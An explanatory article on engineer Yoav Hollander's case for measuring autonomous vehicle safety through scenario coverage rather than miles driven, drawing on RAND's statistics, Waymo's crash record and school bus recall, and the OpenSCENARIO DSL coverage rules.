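# Yoav Hollander on measuring autonomous vehicle safety: coverage versus miles driven

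## Who Yoav Hollander is and what problem he addresses

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself, at least in some conditions, without a human driver. Before a company sends one out with nobody at the wheel, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, and that judgment depends on what they measure. The most familiar measures are the number of miles test vehicles have driven and the number of disengagements, when the self-driving system switches itself off or the safety driver takes over. Yoav Hollander, an engineer who spent much of his career looking for faults in computer chips, thinks the most important things to measure are which driving situations the developers have tested and how the vehicle did in them, and that these counts don't show either.

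Yoav Hollander's method for measuring the safety of autonomous vehicles (AVs) comes from the chip industry, where he helped invent it. He co-founded Foretellix, which sells AV makers the tools to apply it.

### From chips to cars

Hollander studied computer science at Ben-Gurion University. He built a test environment for processors at National Semiconductor's Israeli design centre, then helped develop another that Digital Equipment Corporation's Israeli centre used on nearly all its chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*. In 1992, with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson, he developed e, a programming language for testing hardware designs. An engineer uses e to describe the inputs a chip might receive, and a companion program, Specman, generates test inputs from the description.

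In 1995 he founded InSpec, later called Verisity, to sell Specman. Verisity went public in 2001, and Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design software, bought it for $315 million in 2005, according to the biography of Verisity's former chief executive, Moshe Gavrielov, in Foretellix's *Our team*.

The method behind these products is coverage-driven verification (CDV). A computer generates many random tests within limits that an engineer sets, checks the results automatically and measures which situations the tests reached. The engineer then aims the next tests at the situations they missed. Hollander writes in *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), on the Foretellix blog, that he "co-originated" CDV and that it became the standard methodology for chips. This is his own account, but records from the engineering association IEEE (2019) support much of it. IEEE lists the e language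 as an active standard and, according to its summary of the language, engineers use coverage to steer their testing and to judge how good a design is.

Hollander (2025) says he "led the creation of" three standards: IEEE 1647, the standard for the e language; the Portable Stimulus Standard from Accellera, a chip-industry standards body; and OpenSCENARIO DSL, the automotive standards association ASAM's language for describing driving situations. Many other people also worked on them. According to Design & Reuse's *IEEE Ratifies First Open 'e' Language Standard for Verifying Complex System-on-Chip Designs*, Verisity supplied the underlying technology for IEEE 1647, a working group developed the standard, and 55 experts reviewed and approved it. OpenSCENARIO DSL has a similar history. Foretellix published its own scenario language, M-SDL, under an open licence in 2019, and it also contributed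 the concepts to ASAM's working group.

### A company that sells the method

Foretellix began as a research effort. When Hollander (2015) opened its blog after a trip to an AV testing symposium in Stuttgart, he said it aimed to find out whether CDV could work on systems far bigger than chips. It became a funded company in early 2018. His co-founders were Ziv Binyamini, a colleague from Verisity, and Gil Amid, a former Intel vice president (Sinai, 2020, *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix*). By August 2020 it had raised more than $17 million, employed about 60 people and had paying customers. According to Foretellix, Hollander is its chief technology officer and sits on the board, which Gavrielov chairs.

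Hollander therefore has a financial interest in the answer. If regulators or carmakers accept the argument, they will want tools of the kind Foretellix sells. On 13 May 2019, the company launched one, Foretify, with the slogan that the industry should move from "Quantity of Miles" to "Quality of Coverage" (Foretellix, 2019). The launch announcement dismissed miles and disengagements as "not directly correlated" with the driving situations a vehicle has to be tested on, and presented Foretify as the remedy. The executive quoted in the announcement was Binyamini.

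Hollander's company, Foretellix, sells verification tools, so his claims need support from people who don't sell them. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, though. He described how CDV could apply to AVs in *Dynamic verification in one picture* (2017), on the Foretellix blog, before the company had raised its first funding, and chip engineers had already been using the method for years.

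The Foretellix blog carries the company's name, but Hollander writes it in the first person and for years used it to think aloud about AVs, jokes and doubts included. In *Changing the focus of this blog to AI safety* (June 2025), he announced that the blog would switch to AI safety and that future posts about his "day job", the verification of autonomous systems, would go to a separate company blog. Most of his first-person writing about AVs therefore predates that post.

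### Verification, scenarios and driving domains

Hollander uses "verification" to mean "the process of finding bugs (or unintended consequences) in engineered systems" before they cause trouble, from an annoyed customer to a death. Many engineers use the word more narrowly, as he notes in *Terminology used in this blog*, his Foretellix glossary. They use "verification" for checking that the system was built right and "validation" for checking that the right system was built. Hollander calls both verification, and in his 2017 post on the Foretellix blog he admits that this is "blasphemy". His usage covers mathematical proof as well as running tests, though he expects verification of anything as complicated as a car to rely mostly on tests.

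He also holds that verification is never finished, because no realistic system is free of bugs and no team has unlimited engineers or computers. In his slide talk *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) calls verification an optimisation game in which the team tries to remove as much risk as it can each week with the resources it has.

AVs are tested in scenarios, which are driving situations with adjustable parameters. In a cut-in, for example, another car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the AV. The parameters can include each car's speed, the size of the gap, how abruptly the other driver swerves, whether the road curves, whether it is raining, and whether a camera has failed. Each combination of values is a different concrete test, so eight parameters with ten possible values each give 100 million versions of one manoeuvre.

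Some of those versions may fall outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. A robotaxi's ODD might be certain streets in Phoenix in good weather. Hollander warns that testing inside the ODD is not enough, because a vehicle can end up outside it. If the ODD excludes snow, the developers still have to find out what the vehicle does when snow starts to fall halfway through a trip.

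AVs are also harder to test than chips because they combine software, electronics, machine learning and mechanics, and their pass-fail criteria are "much less well-defined", as Hollander put it in the abstract of a talk to chip engineers that Tessolve hosts. A chip that adds two numbers gets the sum right or wrong, but a tester may have to judge whether an AV's braking was too hard or only a little uncomfortable.

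### A million tests of an arithmetic unit

Chip engineers stopped judging their work by the number of tests long ago. In a post about coverage on the Foretellix blog, Hollander shows why with an imagined arithmetic unit, the part of a chip that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. The unit takes two 32-bit operands and a 2-bit code that selects the operation. Those 66 bits allow 2^66 possible inputs, or about 74 billion billion. A computer checking a million of them every second would need more than two million years to check them all.

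The engineer in the example has a budget of one million runs, each testing one operation. The lazy way to spend it is to pick the operands at random, with every 32-bit number equally likely. Hollander remarks that such a test would probably never include a zero, and the sum is easy to do. A random operand is zero with probability 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A million runs use two million operands, so the chance that at least one of them is zero is

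1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^2,000,000 ≈ 2,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,150. Zero is one of the first values anybody would want to try. Division by zero, which needs the right operation code and a zero in the right place, is rarer still: the whole million runs would include it with a probability of about 1 in 17,000.

Hollander then supposes that the unit multiplies numbers from 0 to 63 by looking up the answer in a table, and uses a slower circuit for everything else. A random run uses the table only if both operands fall in that range and the code selects multiplication. The chance of that happening even once in a million runs is about 1 in 18 billion. The engineer could therefore truthfully report a million passed tests even if the table were full of wrong answers.

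Hollander thinks that picking operands the way customers would is no better for finding bugs. People who use a calculator mostly type small numbers, so tests that imitate them would repeatedly exercise the table but rarely reach the largest number the unit can hold, where sums overflow. He would instead divide the possible values into groups that might behave differently, which he calls buckets, and give each a share of the runs. The buckets cover zero, the largest and smallest numbers, small and large values of either sign, and the numbers 63, 64 and 65, where a designer may have set the boundary of the table one place off. Giving a tenth of the runs a zero operand would provide the engineer with 100,000 such runs.

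Hollander acknowledges that all this depends on guessing where bugs are likely to be. He compares the design to a big box of sand, the bugs to stones hidden in it, and the tests to arrows shot into the box. An engineer who suspects two corners might shoot 30% of the arrows at each and 40% at the rest of the box, because the suspicion may be wrong. Even testing every defined group of values repeatedly doesn't guarantee finding all the bugs, since the engineer may have forgotten a group.

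Similarly, a test vehicle on public roads meets situations about as often as they occur in ordinary traffic on its routes, so most of its miles repeat ones it has already met many times. Ordinary use still has an advantage over tests designed to provoke failures, because it shows how often customers will run into a failure.

### Why he wants a measure at all

In a 2018 post on the Foretellix blog, written after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Hollander argued that society has a moral duty to deploy AVs once they pass a certain level of safety and somebody can demonstrate it convincingly, because waiting would lead to more deaths. The right date would depend on the ODD, so it would differ between limited areas of Phoenix in good weather and all of Bangalore in any weather. He declined to guess the dates.

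He also expected the deaths to continue, and he did the sum. Suppose AVs have become ten times safer than human drivers and cover 10% of the miles driven in the United States. The country has about 100 fatal crashes a day. If humans drove every mile, the tenth that AVs have taken over would account for ten of them. Since AVs are ten times safer, they have one:

100 × 10% × 10% = 1 fatal AV crash a day.

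Human drivers still have the other 90 fatal crashes, so the daily total falls from 100 to 91. That is about 3,300 fewer fatal crashes a year, which would be an enormous success. But AVs would also kill somebody nearly every day, and each victim's family would grieve, while nobody could identify the people the technology had saved.

This calculation assumes that the AVs' miles are as dangerous as the average mile. If the AVs drive only on easy streets in good weather, human drivers would have had fewer than ten fatal crashes over the same miles, so the AVs would prevent fewer crashes. "Ten times safer" has to mean ten times safer than people driving on the same roads in the same conditions.

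Even a sound total would not settle what to do about any one of those daily crashes. That depends on whether the crash was unavoidable or the vehicle had a bug, and on whether the manufacturer had tested that situation and how thoroughly. A company could beat human drivers by a wide margin overall and still have been careless about fog. Hollander wants an agreed framework in which negligent manufacturers get punished but a crash doesn't automatically lead to a long, billion-dollar lawsuit. He also wants non-engineers to be able to use it. For example, after a crash on a left turn across oncoming traffic in fog, anybody should be able to look up whether the manufacturer had tested such turns, how the vehicle did, and how it did on left turns in other bad weather.

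He thinks manufacturers would welcome this too. Someone who knew several carmakers told him that they would make sure to beat clear requirements by 20% if they had any.

Hollander puts a verification system at the centre of his framework, with laws, regulations and engineering standards around it. His company, Foretellix, stands to profit from this. He disclosed in the same post that it was working on such a system, and added that no single organisation could do the whole job. There is still a reasonable argument for including the system. Investigators can learn from a vehicle's recordings what it did in the seconds before a crash, but negligence depends on what the manufacturer did in the months before, and to judge that they need some record of the testing. Hollander also wanted the system to give a rough estimate of deaths per mile under various conditions, which he conceded is "pretty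 hard to do".

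## The case for miles, and Hollander's objections

Hollander conceded that it would be hard to estimate deaths per mile with a testing system. A driving record gives that kind of figure directly, as the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and the result can be compared with that of human drivers on the same roads. This is the best argument for miles. Crashes are the harm that people care about, and the record comes from driving among real drivers and pedestrians. It also includes kinds of crashes that no engineer thought of, because nobody has to list the dangerous situations beforehand. But serious crashes are rare, so it takes an enormous number of miles to count enough of them.

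### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated the number for the research organisation RAND. Suppose that an AV has the same small chance, F, of a death in every mile it drives. The chance of n miles in a row without a death is then (1 − F)^n. If a clean record that long would be very unlikely at rate F, then seeing one is good evidence that the true rate is lower. For a confidence level C, the chance of the clean record has to fall to 1 − C:

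(1 − F)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence that an AV is no worse than that,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. That is the best case, in which there are no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. The same fleet would need 500 years to drive the roughly 11 billion miles required to show that AVs have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety".

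The totals are this large because deaths are so rare. For reported injuries, the first formula gives only 3.9 million miles, and for reported crashes 1.6 million. Hars, on the website Driverless Future, therefore sees no reason to wait for deaths: a car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about machines whose failures may not resemble ours, and Hars accepts that the relation between minor and fatal crashes will differ from the human one. He also objects that F isn't constant. When one car crashes, the developer can correct the fault in every car, so the rate should fall over time. (An update can also add a fault, as Waymo found in 2025.)

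Another complaint is about the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) took RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles for estimating the death rate to within 20%. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would drive that far in 14 years instead of 400. But a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released its product, so this doesn't help anyone decide whether to allow the release.

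Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied in the same discussion that RAND's conclusion is right if miles are the only evidence. He thinks there is always other evidence, since nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. He and his colleagues ask how much the driving should add to the confidence engineers had before it began.

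An invented example shows how much that earlier confidence matters. Suppose a new AV has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. That record is about eight times more likely at the lower rate. An engineer who was already 90% sure that the AV had the lower rate can now be nearly 99% sure, while one who was only 10% sure gets to about 47% and still shouldn't release the car. The same miles can therefore be enough for one developer and far too few for another, depending on how good their earlier testing was.

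### Counting disengagements

A test fleet has few crashes to count, but its safety drivers take over much more often. California required companies testing there to report these disengagements. The number per mile depends on how well the cars drive, but also on when a company tells its safety drivers to take over, what it counts as a disengagement and where it sends the cars, so a falling number doesn't necessarily mean the cars have improved.

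Foretellix makes this argument in *What The Heck Are We Measuring?*, a post about California's 2019 reports written by a former Intel engineer, not by Hollander. The post collects complaints from people at AV companies. Kyle Vogt of Cruise wrote that it is often unclear whether a disengagement reflects a safety problem or the developer's policy on taking over, and Oliver Cameron of Voyage complained that there was no standard definition. Chris Urmson of Aurora asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry area with no other traffic are comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. The post itself calls many test miles "dumb miles", which add nothing new to the testing.

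These people all had an interest in protecting their companies from unflattering comparisons, but their objection is sound. A developer could halve its disengagements by moving its tests to emptier roads, without changing its software. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would improve the number but make testing more dangerous.

The individual events are still worth studying for information that a bare count omits. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can work out afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention, and whether it would have crashed.

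### Waymo's crash record

In 2016 Google's test fleet had 55 cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles behind it. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

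| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injured pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injured cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injured motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The first row means that Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because denser areas have more crashes. It also raises the human count for "any injury", since about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, but not the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo's researchers set out the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the 2025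 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

Waymo's safety benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Other people's driving probably explains much of this difference. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

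The IIHS study matters mainly because Waymo didn't conduct it. AV companies must report even slight contact, whereas many human drivers never tell the police about a dent, so the researchers read the reports on driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 in the same areas and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

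Empty cars also complicate the injury comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. This can't explain the whole reduction, though. Pedestrians and cyclists can be hurt whether or not the car is empty, and Waymo points out that its airbags also deploy when nobody is aboard.

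Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. That distance is just under RAND's minimum of 275 million, but the minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads where Waymo has little or no record.

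Part of the 2016 argument is therefore out of date. Miles can now show that a particular fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, and the evidence for Waymo is strong. But Waymo collected most of those miles by running a taxi service, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to let the service start. A new company still faces the problem RAND described. Waymo itself judges each software release by other tests beforehand, and later uses the crash record to check those judgments.

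### What an average leaves out

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in AV safety, joined the mailing-list discussion in December 2025 with a list of reasons why a good crash rate may not establish that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The first is that every software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate the experience that came before it (Koopman, 2025). Waymo's 271 million miles combine many releases, and the company says, correctly, that splitting them up would leave too few miles for reliable statistics. The average therefore covers a series of slightly different software versions, although the next passenger will ride with the newest one.

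Koopman has the same worry about changes in where and how the cars drive. Waymo's move onto freeways is an example, since its comparison covers only surface streets. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, Waymo had to recall its software in 2026 because a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

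The human baseline is uncertain too. Human crash rates vary widely with conditions, and Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the IIHS counted all crashes worth reporting to the police, including those with no injuries, while Waymo adjusted its human baseline for location and unreported injuries. Both favour Waymo, but quoting either without saying what it counts could badly mislead people.

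Koopman's last point is that risk can concentrate in particular places or behaviours, and that this matters to people even when overall risk is low. Hollander had worked through a version of this problem in 2016, in *Checking probabilistic components* on the Foretellix blog. His example is an AV that sometimes drifts into the next lane. A single drift isn't a bug, and he supposes that one every 100 miles would be acceptable. But if the rate were ten times higher on hilly roads with the sun ahead, the developers would want to know, because the sensor, the model's training or the software might need fixing.

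The average would barely change. If such roads make up 1% of driving (an invented figure) and the car leaves its lane once every 100 miles elsewhere, the overall rate rises by 9%, to about one departure every 92 miles. The danger can grow much faster. Hollander imagines a crash that happens only when two cars in neighbouring lanes drift towards each other at the same moment and neither reacts in time. If each car is ten times as likely to drift, the chance that both drift at once becomes 10 × 10 = 100 times as high.

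His remedy is to keep a separate rate for each combination of conditions, such as hilly or flat, sun ahead or not, and low, medium or high speed. He admits that this works only for conditions somebody thought to separate, and that the team would have to repeat it for every software release, since any release could introduce a similar new problem.

### Waymo and the school buses

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in how its cars responded to school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars would stop, but sometimes drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted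 what other road users would do, and it then classified some stopped cars as blocking the bus and directed them to move.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so there was less than one citation per million miles. That rate doesn't show how often the cars drove on when they met a stopped bus. It looks negligible as an average, but a parent at the bus stop would rather know how the cars behave around stopped buses.

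Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents came after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

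This is a real case of a good average hiding a specific failure, and it also supports Koopman's warning about updates. It differs from Hollander's lane-departure example because drifting over a line is tolerable if it is rare, while driving past a stopped school bus is always illegal, so a tester can recognise the fault without statistics. Nobody has established that Waymo's cars did worse at school buses than people do. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

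The case also counts a little in favour of miles, because Waymo first noticed the behaviour by monitoring its cars on the road. But school buses are a familiar part of American traffic, and it would have been much better to find the fault by testing the August release around them before using it to carry passengers.

### Hollander's case against Monte Carlo simulation

Simulated miles put nobody at risk, and a developer with enough computers can run billions of them. An obvious plan is to match the mix of speeds, road types, manoeuvres and pedestrians expected in real traffic, which engineers often call Monte Carlo simulation. Hollander argued against relying on it in *Don't stay in Monte Carlo (for AV verification)* (2019), also on the Foretellix blog.

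Hollander accepts it for a new AV, which first has to learn to turn, merge and obey traffic lights. Once the AV can do these things, he wants most of the testing to move to the remaining 5% of driving. By then the developers have tested the ordinary 95% heavily but have barely tested the huge variety of situations in the other 5%, such as a woman walking a bicycle across a dark highway, or the moments just after an accident. A big fleet will meet such situations regularly, and he expects most of its remaining bugs to appear there.

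Hollander doesn't derive the 5% from data, but a made-up calculation makes the argument clearer. Suppose that failures are 100 times likelier per mile in the rare 5% than in the rest. The share of failures that happen there is

(5 × 100) / (5 × 100 + 95 × 1) = 500 / 595 ≈ 84%.

A simulation that copied real traffic would spend 95% of its runs on the ordinary situations where the other 16% of failures happen. That 16% depends on how much more likely failures are in the rare situations. If they were only ten times as likely there, the rare situations would account for 34% of failures, and at 19 times they would account for half. So how far Hollander is right about a given AV depends on how good it already is at ordinary driving.

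Statisticians have a reply, which is to test the rare situations more often and correct for it afterwards. They call this importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and Q(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure in situation x then counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures instead of one. Suppose the tester gives half of 20,000 runs to the rare 5%. A failure there gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a failure in ordinary driving gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the AV fails in 1 of every 100 rare runs and 1 of every 10,000 ordinary ones, the tester can expect 100 rare failures and one ordinary failure:

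(100 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 20,000 = 0.000595.

That matches the true failure rate in real traffic, which is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000595. If the 20,000 runs had copied real traffic, they would have given the same answer on average, but from about 12 failures instead of 101. The estimate would have been much less precise, and the engineers would have had fewer failures to learn from. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used a version of the method in 2019 to estimate how often OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software, would crash in simulated ordinary traffic.

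Hollander had considered reweighting in his 2016 post. If the tests include ten times as many sharp turns as real driving, he wrote, dividing the number of bugs by ten is "hopelessly naïve", because the effects mostly don't scale in proportion. This is a good objection to dividing by ten, but a weaker one to importance sampling, which gives every run its own weight and doesn't require the effects to be proportional. Importance sampling does require the real-life probability of each complete combination of conditions, including how often sharp turns coincide with rain, heavy traffic and a dirty camera. The tests must also have some chance of producing every combination that matters.

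In 2019 Hollander rejected the claim that Monte Carlo simulation can reliably estimate the probability of failure for complex systems with a lot of software. A cause he suggests for lane departures helps explain why. Under some conditions, the process that watches for departures might get delayed. If the simulator never reproduces the delay, no run will contain the failure, so there will be nothing to reweight, and even a very precise estimate may leave out the bug.

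## The case for coverage: measuring which situations have been tested

Hollander proposes coverage-driven verification, the method he brought from the chip industry, as an alternative to copying real traffic. In Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics* (2019), he used the example of overtaking to explain how to measure coverage for AVs.

### From a plan to a gap

The engineers start with a verification plan, which divides the testing into scenarios. For each scenario they choose the parameters to record, such as an overtaking car's speed and the side on which it passes. They split each parameter into buckets, such as speeds of 70 to 80 km/h. They also decide which parameters to cross, which means counting combinations of their buckets. Finally, they give each bucket a weight and a desired number of hits (runs that fall into it).

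Choosing what to cover is mostly a matter of judgment. Hollander wrote in his 2016 post on the Foretellix blog that coverage should be "a reflection of our fears". If an engineer suspects that the side and the speed interact, they will ask for the cross, meaning coverage of the combinations of the two. Otherwise, they can use the runs for other tests.

A computer then generates the runs. The engineers set constraints, such as a road with at least two lanes, and the computer picks everything else at random. Automatic checkers flag collisions and warning signs, such as a near miss or a car running a red light. According to Hollander, on a typical Monday the team reviews the weekend's runs, looks for areas with too little coverage, groups the failures, refines the scenarios and starts again. The team gives junctions more weight if many bugs turn up there, and adds driving on the left if the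 company plans to expand to Japan.

In Hollander's example, the team has run the overtaking scenario 2,000 times. In 500 of those runs the overtaking car passed on the right, and in 90 its speed was between 70 and 80 km/h. No run had both. If side and speed were independent, the expected number would be

2,000 × (500 / 2,000) × (90 / 2,000) = 22.5.

The chance of getting none would then be less than one in a billion, so the gap almost certainly has a cause other than chance, and thousands more runs of the same kind probably won't fill it. Perhaps a constraint written for another purpose rules the combination out, or the only simulated roads with room on the right have low speed limits.

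It also matters which car is overtaking. If another car overtakes the AV, the testers control its side and speed and can specify the missing combination directly. If the AV is overtaking, it controls both, and the testers can only set up conditions that might lead to that combination, such as a slow car in the left lane and an empty lane on the right. Perhaps the AV does not pass on the right at that speed, which would be correct in some countries.

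Some combinations are very hard to reach. One technique Hollander describes is to save the simulation when it gets close to the wanted situation, then run it many times from that point with different random choices. But he warned in 2016 that although many people had tried to automate the search for missing coverage, few of their tools were widely used.

### Turning hits into a grade

Software compares the number of hits in each bucket with a target and combines the results into a grade from 0 (nothing covered) to 1 (everything covered). Hollander gives no formula, but a simple one would divide each bucket's hits by its target, cap the result at 1 and take a weighted average across buckets.

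The same 2,000 runs can get different grades depending on how the team calculates them. Suppose the team wanted 500 runs on the right, 200 at 70 to 80 km/h and 50 with both (the cross). The three scores are then 1, 0.45 and 0, which average 0.48. If the cross counts three times as much as each of the others, the grade falls to (1 + 0.45 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 0.29. If the team only checks whether each bucket has any hits, the grade is 2/3, or 0.67.

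The targets are there because one hit is rarely enough. A bucket covers many different runs, and a bug may show up in only a few of them. If a bug appears in 2% of the runs in its bucket, 50 runs have a 64% chance of exposing it and 150 runs have a 95% chance. But the runs have to differ, because repeating one run 150 times with the same random seed would fill the bucket and add almost nothing. Hollander mentions this as a trap for software designed to maximise the grade.

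The grade usually climbs quickly, levels off, and climbs again when the engineers write scenarios for the situations they missed. It can also drop suddenly when they realise from a newly found bug that they need more buckets, so a drop can mean that the testing is improving.

### Coverage and performance

Coverage measures whether the testers tried a situation. They need a separate measure of how well the vehicle did in it, because a vehicle could crash in every run and still get a coverage grade of 1.

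Hollander's example is the minimum time to collision. At any moment, the time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. A gap of 7 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives 0.7 seconds. Hollander supposes that the worst value in 2,000 runs was 0.7 seconds and that it occurred in 50 of them. Are those 50 runs failures?

Whether 0.7 seconds is a good result depends on the scenario. If another driver swerved into a tiny gap, it may be very good. If the AV was following a slow car along a straight, empty road, it should never have come that close. So somebody has to write a formula that turns the raw number into a performance grade for each kind of scenario, and choose a threshold below which the software reports an error. The right threshold also varies with the country and the state of the project. For example, a team with 10,000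 failing runs a night may want to see only the worst.

This is hard work, as Hollander says, and it makes performance grades depend on the engineers' judgment almost as much as coverage grades do. But the raw values remain available, so someone who disagrees with the formula can look at the 50 runs.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Take ten parameters with five buckets each. Crossing all of them gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Crossing only every pair of parameters gives 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125. The numbers between these extremes also grow quickly:

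| Parameters crossed at a time | Combinations to cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 131,250 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

Covering every pair takes even fewer runs than the table suggests, because each run includes one combination from each of the 45 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen runs could include all 1,125 combinations at least once.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions may still miss a bug that needs three conditions together. For example, an AV might fail only on a curve, in rain, with a dirty camera. The tests could include rain on a curve with a clean camera, a dirty camera on a dry curve, and a dirty camera in rain on a straight road. They would cover every pair of the three conditions, and the AV would pass every test.

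*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. The paper also gives a reason for caution about AVs, whose object-recognition neural networks may be sensitive to odd combinations of properties. In one example, the box that the network drew around a detected object changed size when only the colours of a vehicle and a pedestrian's trousers changed.

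Hollander regards all-pairs testing as a fallback for teams with no time to think about which crosses matter. He would choose the important crosses and randomize the other parameters, so that the runs also cover some of the remaining combinations by chance. For instance, he might ask for every bucket to be filled again in dense traffic during a snowstorm, but not in every kind of weather.

In practice, coverage usually measures only single parameters or combinations of two or three, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026). Mühlenstädt and Bause propose describing each traffic scene as a graph, in which the vehicles are points and lines connect those that are following, beside or facing one another. Software can then search for a pattern, such as two cars in one lane with a third alongside, however many other vehicles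 are present. Fixed parameters work poorly when the number of vehicles changes. But people still have to list the patterns to search for. A second version needs no list because it trains a neural network to place similar scenes close together, but this makes it harder to say what a gap in coverage means.

### A language for scenarios and their coverage

Testers need a precise way to describe the situations they test. Foretellix designed the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL) so that testers could describe a scenario, measure its coverage, run it on several testing platforms and share it with others, as Hollander explained in Foretellix's *M-SDL, the autonomous vehicles verification language, is now open* (2019). Its ideas went into OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language). ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 of OpenSCENARIO DSL in March and lists 26 organisations as its authors,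 including BMW, Bosch, Siemens, Tencent and Foretellix.

The rules in ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* follow Hollander's method closely. A tester could request the overtaking counts in three lines:

```
cover(overtake_side, target: 500)
cover(overtake_speed, unit: kph, range: [50..130], every: 10, target: 200)
cover(side_and_speed, items: [overtake_side, overtake_speed], target: 50)
```

The first line counts overtaking on the left and on the right, the second splits the speeds into eight buckets, and the third crosses the two to give 16 combinations. But the standard doesn't specify how to calculate a coverage grade, so two tools that follow it correctly can grade the same runs differently.

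ASAM also maintains an older format, OpenSCENARIO XML, for scenarios that script each vehicle's movements precisely. Gamage and Gamage (2026) estimate in *OSC2Runner* that a scenario that takes 150 to 300 lines in XML takes about 20 to 50 in the DSL. But they report that most scenario testing still uses XML, because existing simulators can't run the DSL directly. They built a DSL translator for the open-source simulator CARLA. *VAST* (2026), which describes another testing tool, calls the DSL "still evolving" and its learning curve steep.

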